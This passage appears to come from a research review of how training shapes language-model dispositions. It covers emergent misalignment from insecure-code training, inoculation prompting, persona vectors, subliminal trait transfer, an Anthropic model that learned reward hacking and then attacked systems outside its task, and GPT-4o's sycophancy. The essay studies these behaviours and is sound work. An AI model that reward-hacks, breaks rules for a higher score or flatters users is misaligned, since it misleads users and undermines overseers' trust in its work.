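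### Learning rates and the limits of the KL explanation

KL divergence predicts forgetting better in some experiments than in others. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When they trained a one-billion-weight Llama model on general knowledge, imitating its own earlier replies led to a smaller KL divergence but more forgetting than imitating another model's replies. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a reward-trained model kept more of its old abilities and internal circuits than an imitation-trained one, despite a larger KL divergence. KL divergence may therefore help predict forgetting without fully explaining it.

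In simple mathematical models, too, on-policy training does not always preserve old behaviour better than imitation. Chen and colleagues represented a model's behaviour as a probability distribution along a line, with the new task as a peak some distance from the old behaviour. If the model began with a single peak, a reward-like method lost more of the old behaviour than imitation did by the time both had learned the new task. If the model began with separate peaks for old and new behaviour, the reward-like method moved the new peak and left the old one nearly intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives strong retention for a reward-like method in a similar model, but the method's target explicitly includes the old behaviour. Imitation can also avoid strong forgetting in that model if the training data include some old examples.

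Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the evidence more directly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen settings. They repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment in which a Llama model lost 38.5 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, imitation matched GRPO's gain on general knowledge and caused essentially no forgetting. In another experiment, they taught a seven-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools. A gentler setting scored about one point lower on the new task but more than nine points higher on the old ones.

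Joshi and colleagues then compared imitation with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own reply and a second copy, which has been shown the correct example, supplies target probabilities for each word. They chose each method's settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old ones. On chemistry, imitation gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old ones, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On questions from the American bar exam, imitation gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When they allowed a loss of at most three points, imitation gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

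These results show that imitation doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, but on-policy training still has some advantage when the new task is hard to learn without disturbing old abilities. The results also don't show that learning rates explain the findings of *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 with rewards and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 with imitation, so both methods could use the gentler settings in that range. However, they didn't test the language models below 0.00001, where imitation might have done better.

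### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after training. Reward-based and preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas imitation left 6% to 15% unchanged. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or beat those from the first run on tests, and more than 90% of their weights were the same.

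Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference in how many weights change mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself. When one Qwen model was trained to imitate its own filtered replies, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. In two other models, preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. As with forgetting, how closely the text resembled the model's own writing seemed to matter more than whether the method used rewards. Some of these comparisons relied on released models whose training also differed in other ways.

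However, an "unchanged" weight may have received an update that was too small for the computer to store. Many training programs use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight's stored value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reward-based training is about 0.000003. The program usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these small steps add up, so the bfloat16 value would change after about 26 such steps in the same direction.

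Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms that the conversion to 16 bits causes this effect, based on tests of a 30-billion-weight model with five kinds of reward-based training. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers throughout, performance was identical and no weights stayed unchanged. Reward-based training therefore makes many changes that are too small to show in 16-bit values, so the claim that it leaves most of a network untouched is not literally true.

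Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured how many weights training leaves unchanged, using a test suited to 16-bit numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored any difference up to 0.00001, which could hide a real change in a very small weight. With the new test, reward-based training left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and imitation left 0.6% to 18.8%. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reward-based training, most of the previously unchanged weights changed too.

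Zhu and colleagues also found that five models tended to change the same weights during training, which rounding alone does not explain. The models began from the same weights but were trained on different data with different reward methods. In one block of the network, any two runs shared about 58% of the weights that either had changed, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated parts of the network, which altered the weights but preserved what the network computed. The rotation left the model's disposition the same, so the location of the changes depended on how the weights realised that disposition. This does not show whether the rotated model would behave differently after training.

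The size of a weight change is also poor evidence about where the training text came from. Evolution strategies and GRPO both score a model's own answers, but in Hoy and colleagues' comparison, evolution strategies moved the weights much further. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that imitation changed the weights more than rewards did in every layer. It suggests that these changes overwrite what earlier reward-based training had taught, and that the effect might reverse if the reward-based updates were larger.

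### New abilities and more probable outputs

Reward-based training can reward only the replies a model produces, so researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or just makes some outputs it could already produce more likely. Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

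Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. After training, it solves the first problem in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while its average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, even though it can now solve only one of the two problems.

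Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. They concluded that all the reasoning paths of the reward-trained models were already present in the starting models, and that after training the models could no longer produce some correct paths. On this view, reward-based training strengthens tendencies the model already had, as it did with random rewards.

ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, supports the opposite view. According to Zhu and colleagues, who analysed one of its models, training ran for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. ProRL's developers reported success on some problems that the starting model had failed however often it tried. Also in 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to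 combine operations it had not practised together, and to build longer chains than it had trained on. Imitation training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and a model gets each right 1% of the time, independently of the other. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, and its pass@256 is about 2.5%. If rewards on easier problems raise its success rate on each step to 50%, it solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Each update only made sampled replies more likely, but together the updates led the model to regularly solve a problem it had almost never solved before, much as Neander argued about cumulative selection. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so whether a solution was "already present" depends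 on how many attempts one counts.

More recent work combines rewards with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond a model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies rewards. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result is evidence that rewards can make newly introduced reasoning patterns reliable. It doesn't show that rewards alone can extend what a model can do, because the teacher's guidance introduced the new patterns.

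The dispute bears on how much the flattering assistant's starting disposition limits its later one. An assistant that almost never criticises a story gives users little criticism to approve of. Longer training on easier steps, or a few supplied examples of good criticism, could weaken that limit, though.

### What the experiments vary

Experiments that directly compare rewards with imitation usually start both runs from the same model, then vary who writes the training text or how the program uses scores. Because the starting weights are the same, differences in the results cannot come from them. If a difference remains after researchers have chosen the settings carefully, as in the bar exam experiment, it is good evidence that on-policy training is a distinct causal route through the model's own text.

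The same design does not test whether dispositions play a causal role. Two runs that start from identical weights also start with identical dispositions, so dispositions cannot explain the difference between the runs either. They still influence both runs, through the sampled replies in one and the model's prediction errors on the supplied text in the other.

The Qwen and Gemma models differ in starting disposition, since the same supplied answers suited one better than the other, but they also differ in design, weights and earlier training. Chen and colleagues' simulations allow a cleaner comparison, in which changing the starting probabilities reversed which training method caused more forgetting. But the simulated learners consist of little more than their probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether two networks with the same disposition and different weights would learn alike.

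Kim could therefore accept all the experimental results. Testing the role of a disposition still requires two comparisons that follow from Woodward's account. The first is between similar assistants with different tendencies, and the second is between assistants that flatter equally but have unrelated weights.

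## Experiments on whether a model's traits steer further training

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated requests. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imitate 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained code with security flaws and did not mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed hostility towards people or gave harmful advice when asked ordinary questions.

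The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing that the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is the better guide.

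Betley and colleagues also ran a control with the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Both runs started from the same weights and trained on nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the requests.

This counts against the view that training simply reinforces an output. An update makes an output more probable in response to a particular request, and the request affects both the error and the Jacobian, which describes how the network's outputs change with each weight. Training the flattering assistant to imitate the same paragraph of praise could therefore have different effects depending on whether the user had asked for an honest opinion or a cheerful blurb. But the control doesn't show that a model's existing traits steer its training, because both runs began with the same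 traits.

The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, using models trained on secure code for comparison, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment usually appeared late, when the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Models that scored as better aligned at the start worsened more. This isn't clear evidence that a starting trait shaped the result, because a higher starting score also leaves more room to drop.

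Nadaf tested whether the request affected the first update to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. On identical code, the version without the teaching purpose pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of the groups of test questions. The difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a first update on harmless chat pointed further towards misalignment than either. After 375 updates, models trained on the version without the teaching purpose gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. So the request affected the gradient in this model, but the model's behaviour did not follow the pattern that Betley and colleagues had found.

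### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Developers can deliberately use the request to influence what a model learns from training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, which they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other requests too. They trained another copy on the same answers, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the instruction after training. This model answered in English, though often still in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, training on the same answers produced a model that spoke Spanish and almost never used capitals.

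The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, it learned to write insecure code but gave very few misaligned answers elsewhere. An instruction that described the code's flaws also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them did not.

The instruction works partly because it shrinks the error in each update. If it raises the model's probability for a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the update has little left to correct. Tan and colleagues argue that less surprising examples put less pressure on the model to change everywhere. Wichers and colleagues report a pattern consistent with this in a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it remains afterwards. Developers can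 therefore choose an instruction by testing candidates on the starting model, without a full training run.

Inoculation may do more than make the error smaller. Nadaf found that it also changed the direction of the first update, which pointed less towards misaligned answers. One possible reason is that an explicit request lets the model produce insecure code through circuits for following instructions. Strengthening circuits associated with malice would then add little to the probability of the code. Nadaf did not check whether the change in direction lasted until the end of training.

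Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to intervening on a disposition. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with "You are Bob" before each one. The model acquired a much weaker general tendency to speak Spanish than it would have without that instruction. The same instruction did not have this effect on a model that had never learned about Bob.

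Both models were trained on the same examples in the second stage, so the difference in outcome came from the association that one of them had already learned. Under Woodward's amended definitions, the association is a cause of the later disposition, even though the researchers had to change weights to create it. However, "You are Alice" was much less effective at preventing a general habit of using capitals. The researchers also didn't compare models that had the same association but unrelated weights, so the experiment can't show whether it matters how the weights realise the association.

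Inoculation changes which requests bring out a trait but does not remove the trait from the model. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misaligned answers with some instructions given after training, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that models can still produce unwanted behaviour when a user explicitly asks for it. This is still a change of disposition, since a disposition covers all inputs, but a test that uses only ordinary questions could miss most of the change.

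### Directions for traits inside the network

Other researchers intervene on the network's activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes a text. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. To find the vector for a trait, they instruct a model to show the trait, and then to show its opposite. They average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other.

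Suppose two units have average activations of 3 and 1 when the assistant flatters, and 1 and 2 when it is candid. The persona vector for flattery is the difference, (2, −1). Adding a multiple of it to the activations makes the assistant flatter more, and subtracting it makes the assistant flatter less. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the engineer stops adding the vector.

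An engineer can also add the vector during training, which Chen and Arditi recommended as a way to prevent unwanted traits. If the training examples are full of flattery, the vector supplies some of the flattery that training would otherwise build into the weights. The engineer removes the vector after training, which also removes the flattery it supplied. This resembles inoculation, but it changes the activations instead of adding an instruction.

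In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models. Training on examples of flattery or invented facts raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the largest vectors in place during training, flattery scores ended at 28%, 60% and 76%, while scores for invented facts stayed between 70% and 95%. These are single runs, but they suggest the method weakens a trait without reliably preventing it.

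The vectors also changed other behaviour. In one Qwen model, the vector for invented facts reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still scored 77.3% for inventing facts. Adding a persona vector is therefore an ambiguous intervention, like raising total cholesterol, where the effect depends on which type of cholesterol rises. *VSPO* (2026) similarly notes that such vectors can involve several attributes at once, and that their effects depend on where and how strongly an engineer applies them.

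In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for relevant directions without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many components, few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers.

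The most effective component, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad advice. This is good evidence that the feature affects answers. But the researchers intervened after training, when the weights no longer changed, so these experiments don't show that the feature affected the weights.

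Nadaf instead intervened during training, first finding a few directions in the untouched Qwen model that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, then removing them from the activations throughout training on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training examples, so removing the directions may have prevented it from learning any bad conduct.

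Blocking changes to the weights along the same directions made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block. The model evidently had other ways to acquire the trait. Subtracting a persona direction during training can also unexpectedly increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensates for the subtraction, and that the compensation remains when the subtraction stops.

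These experiments show that internal states associated with a trait can affect the weights that training produces, but they do not isolate behaviour as the cause. Adding a flattery vector changes both the probabilities of the assistant's replies and how those probabilities depend on each weight, and either change could alter the update. The training text was fixed, so the vectors could not have worked by giving the model different outputs to learn from. A test of behaviour itself would have to replace the outputs and leave the activations alone, as the clamp on the assistant's replies would.

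### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. In the standard experiment, as *Mechanist* (2026) describes it, researchers create a teacher by giving a model a trait through training or instruction. The teacher answers unrelated requests, and the researchers discard any answers that might be linked to the trait. They then train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers and test it for the trait. For example, training on lists of numbers written by a teacher that likes owls can make the student choose owls more often as its favourite animal.

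This works mainly when teacher and student share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and one small gradient step gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights by δ. If J is the Jacobian for some unrelated requests, the teacher's outputs for those requests change by approximately Jδ. A student that imitates them has an error of −Jδ, so with squared error its own step is

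change in student's weights = η × Jᵀ × J × δ

To find how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, we take its dot product with δ, which gives η times the squared length of Jδ. Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, never in the opposite direction. Since the teacher's step made the trait stronger, a small enough step partly in the same direction makes it stronger in the student too, whatever the requests are about.

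A network with three weights, a, b and c, shows how this happens. It answers a question about numbers with ab and a question about owls with ac, and a higher ac means a greater liking for owls. The teacher and student both start with all three weights at 1. One step of training on the owl question, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the teacher's weights to 1.1, 1 and 1.1. Its answer about numbers rises from 1 to 1.1, because both answers use a. The student then trains for one step on the numbers question alone, with 1.1 as the target. Its weights become 1.01, 1.01 and 1, and its liking for owls rises from 1 to 1.01.

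A second student begins with weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so it gives the same answers as the first. After the same lesson, its answer about numbers rises to 1.0426, compared with 1.0201 for the first student, but its liking for owls rises only to 1.0025, a quarter of the first student's increase. The students had identical dispositions before the lesson, so the difference must come from the weights that realised them.

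This is why subliminal learning favours an explanation based on weights. If the numbers carried a recognisable message about owls, a student from another model family should be able to learn it too. The theorem depends only on how the same weights produce the responses to both kinds of request. The teacher's trait is still a cause, because a teacher that liked cats would have produced different numbers, but whether a teacher's numbers give a student the trait depends on the student's weights.

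The theorem covers only a single small training step, whereas real students take many. It also requires a change in the teacher's weights, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that likes owls only because it was instructed to. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the explanation in language models by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, which gave them more arbitrary connections in common. The transfer of animal preferences became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the transfer had depended on meaningful associations, such as a link between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened it.

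Meaning may still play some part. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits pass to one another in clusters, and that these clusters recur across models and kinds of training text. Pure noise would not obviously produce them. The effect also seems fragile, because shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers destroys it, even though a shuffled list looks just as random to a person.

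Comparing students from different model families comes close to comparing models with the same tendency but unrelated weights. A Gemma and a Llama model might choose owls equally often at first and then respond differently to training on the same numbers. But unlike the two students in the example, they would also differ in much of their other behaviour.

### Rewards for cheating

All the experiments so far trained models to imitate supplied text. In 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when a model earns rewards by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated security tests, the model then broke rules and attacked computer systems outside its task to score better. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

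The resulting trait appeared in situations much more serious than the training tasks, but mainly when something was scoring the model's work. In tests without a clear scorer, or with no way to gain from misconduct, the model seemed well behaved. The researchers also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

The comparison with the starting version shows that training produced the misconduct. The cheating that earned rewards was the model's own output, so the model's outputs also shaped its later weights. An early tendency to cheat may have reinforced itself, with rewards for small cheats making bolder ones likely enough to occur and be rewarded too. That would be the cumulative selection that Neander described. To test this, Anthropic would need to start with several versions of the model that differed in how readily they cheated.

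Wang and colleagues came closer to that test by rewarding two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one with safety training and one without, for giving incorrect answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. When they ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o using imitation, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when the model writes its own training text.

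We would expect this if a model's starting traits steer training by making some outputs more likely. A model that rarely gives malicious answers produces few that can be rewarded, whereas training by imitation uses the same supplied text for every model. But the evidence is limited because the reward and imitation experiments used different models, and the two versions of o3-mini differed in their weights and earlier training as well as their tendencies.

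### Characters or shared features

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, offer an interpretation that covers many of these results. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of character because it has to predict text by and about them. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. In their view, each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

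On this view, a programmer who secretly leaves flaws in code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. A programmer who supplies flawed code for a course is just being helpful. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation in the same way and compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Approval of the flattering assistant's insincere praise would make it more like someone who prefers pleasing people to being honest, so its behaviour should also change on subjects other than short stories.

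Evidence from inside networks gives some support to the idea that further training reuses features a model already has. The toxic persona feature responds to fictional and real characters in ordinary text, so training on bad advice did not have to create it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors from very early in pretraining can still steer the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that reused features may simply be easier for researchers to find than new ones. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

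A rival view is that training changes the internal features active in its examples, and so changes behaviour on any other request that uses the same features. This explanation requires no inference about a character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, support a version of this view. Before training, they measured how close the model's activations on each test question were to its average activations on the training requests. Answers to closer questions tended to become more misaligned after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 combinations of model and training data.

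Li and colleagues then instructed untrained models to act as an evil character. The correlation averaged only −0.08, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. However, the correlation varied widely across the four models, from −0.66 to +0.69. They also rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This result is harder for the persona view to explain, because the content should be about equally good evidence of a bad character in either form. A defender of that view could reply that people judge character partly from the setting.

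Reward hacking fits both views. The Anthropic model might have taken on the character of someone who will do anything for a high score, or training might have strengthened features that are active when a scorer is present.

Nadaf tried to distinguish between similar views by spreading a fixed amount of bad training text over four subjects instead of one. If a model infers a character from the text, bad conduct in several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one. The probability of misaligned answers rose by more than the separate effects predicted. But aligned answers also became more probable, and the result reversed on a measure that counted both. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

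A better experiment would use invented characters, as Tan and colleagues did with Alice and Bob. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that Alice praises weak stories and recommends trains over planes, while Bob writes in capitals and ends his replies with proverbs. A second copy would learn the same traits with two swapped, so that Alice ends her replies with proverbs and Bob recommends trains. Researchers would then train both copies to praise weak stories, without mentioning any names. If training selects a character, the first copy should also start recommending trains, and the second should start ending its replies with proverbs.

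Even then, a supporter of the rival view could say that learning about Alice had created features that her traits share. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment in models with unrelated starting weights, and measure beforehand how much the features for those traits overlap. If praise also strengthened Alice's other trait to about the same degree in every model, however much the features overlapped, the character would pass Woodward's test and be the better explanation. If the effect instead rose and fell with the overlap among models that had learned the same facts about Alice, the features would explain it, and the character would add nothing to the explanation.

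## What has been seen in widely used models

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This is the closest real case to the flattering assistant. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

### GPT-4o and its users' approval

The update reached all ChatGPT users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and early data that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, without changing the weights, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

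OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. During reward-based training, several signals score each reply, and their relative weighting shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the recency of the data, together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so "likely" amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its account an early assessment.

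The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared a few days earlier and attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also described thumbs signals as a regular part of how the company trains its models, whereas the later account presents them as an addition. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that this seemed to be their first use as a training signal, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the signals in some other way, but neither explains the discrepancy.

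In the invented example, a user's approval of a reply goes straight into the update, but GPT-4o's training involved more steps. Users pressed the buttons under replies from versions of ChatGPT already in use, and OpenAI turned those presses into a scoring signal. The model in training then wrote new replies, and the program made the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI has not said how it turned presses into scores, though a reward model would be the usual way. Either way, the older versions' replies affected the new weights by helping to set the scoring standard, and the new model's own replies affected them because training selected among those replies by score.

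An existing tendency to flatter may have helped too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the restored version, from late March, was one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive called too sycophantic. A flattering version would have given users plenty of flattery to approve of. But OpenAI has not published how often that version flattered users or how much more often they approved when it did. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for flattery, so even the size of the April change is unknown.

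User approval also influenced which model was released. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes and tested a handful on some users. People preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it. As with Sober's classroom, choosing HH does not explain why HH itself flattered users. The reporters describe an internal inquiry which found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's published conclusion was less firm.

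OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to flatter less by scoring its replies for flattery and using the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The training program computed a measure of flattery, which training on approval alone never does, but it still scored individual replies and not the disposition behind them. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the new signal.

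### A habit of mentioning goblins

A more trivial habit is better documented. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Replies in that style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as in all the others.

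OpenAI's staff compared replies to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the replies that mentioned them got a higher reward for sounding nerdy. Because the replies were to the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks inviting both goblins and high scores. But the scorer may have rewarded something that tends to come with goblins, such as a joking tone, rather than the goblins themselves, just as the toy in Sober's example selects green balls because they are small. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same reply and scoring it again.

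The program gave this reward only when the instructions specified the nerdy style. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. One would expect this, since the model uses the same weights for every request.

The habit could also enter the weights through imitation training. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded replies contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and some of the model's replies become examples for later imitation training. Its staff found many goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, and that model mentioned them even more often, although it never launched with the nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

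There is some evidence for each link in this loop, so the case is stronger than GPT-4o's. The evidence is weakest for the last link, because OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without the goblin examples. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from those examples and how much came from rewards or from weights carried over from an earlier model.

### Claude 3 Opus and its statements of motive

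Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, often explains its motives without being asked. For example, it may add that it wants to help because it loves humanity, not out of ego. Some people who have studied the model closely find its concern for doing good unusually deep, and in early 2026 they were discussing the hypothesis that its habit of explaining its motives helped produce this concern.

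In the proposed mechanism, an earnest statement of motive early in a reply makes a caring continuation more likely, because each new word depends on the words already written. If training rewards the reply, the update makes both the statement and the continuation more probable, and perhaps also strengthens whatever circuits were active at the time, within the limits already described. The next round of replies then contains more such statements for training to reward. Models may sometimes act strategically during training, but the hypothesis does not require it, and its supporters think the process was mostly unintended.

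The idea is plausible, because emergent misalignment shows that training on narrow examples can make a model behave worse in many other situations. Training on sincere-sounding replies might improve behaviour just as broadly. But Anthropic has not published the replies that Claude 3 Opus gave during training or the scores they received, so the hypothesis rests on how the finished model writes.

It also has an arithmetic problem, because a model that constantly states its motives does so in failed replies as well as successful ones. If the statements appear in 80% of replies, and those replies score no better on average than the rest, the expected change in how often they appear is zero. Raising the reward for all replies would not change that, as we saw with the learner with two equally rewarded acts. Clipping could favour the habit because it was common, as it did with random rewards, but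 nobody has shown that this happened here.

The statements must therefore have been associated with higher scores, and the simplest explanation is that the reward model scored responses higher for containing them. Supporters of the hypothesis accept that this is probably part of the explanation. If it is the full explanation, the reward model determined the direction of the change, and the model's own habit affected only the speed. The main question would then be why the reward model favoured these statements.

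The hypothesis becomes more distinctive if a statement of motive improved the rest of the reply and that improvement earned the higher score. Training would then have strengthened such statements even if they did not directly affect the score. Anthropic could test this by having the model continue half-finished replies, with the statements either left in or cut out, and comparing the scores of the continuations. The scorer would see only the continuations.

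It is also unclear why other Claude models did not turn out the same way, since Anthropic trained several of them on largely the same written principles. Supporters suggest that, by luck, a few unusually sincere replies may have earned rewards at the right time and shaped the rest of the model's training. That would be a remarkable effect for individual outputs to have on later weights, and it is nearly impossible to confirm from one training run.

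A less mysterious candidate is *character training*, which trains a model towards a written list of traits. Anthropic introduced it with the Claude 3 models. One researcher tested whether something similar would produce the habit in GPT-4.1. The model answered questions with a list of 15 traits in view, such as putting humanity's good before its own interests, and then answered them again without the list. The researcher trained it on about 350 examples to prefer the first kind of answer. In a later test, GPT-4o searched the private reasoning of several models for unprompted explanations of their own motives. It found them in every sample from the retrained GPT-4.1, nearly as often in Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less often in the other models.

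So the habit may be a predictable result of training a model to act out a character and justify its answers in terms of that character. The study was small, with one model and one list of traits, and the resulting personality was rather exaggerated. It tested only whether character training produces the habit, not whether the habit then deepens the character. Two details are mild evidence that it does not. The retrained GPT-4.1 did not reproduce the other behaviour that made Claude 3 Opus stand out in the same test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the habit too, although supporters of the hypothesis regard its ethics as shallower.

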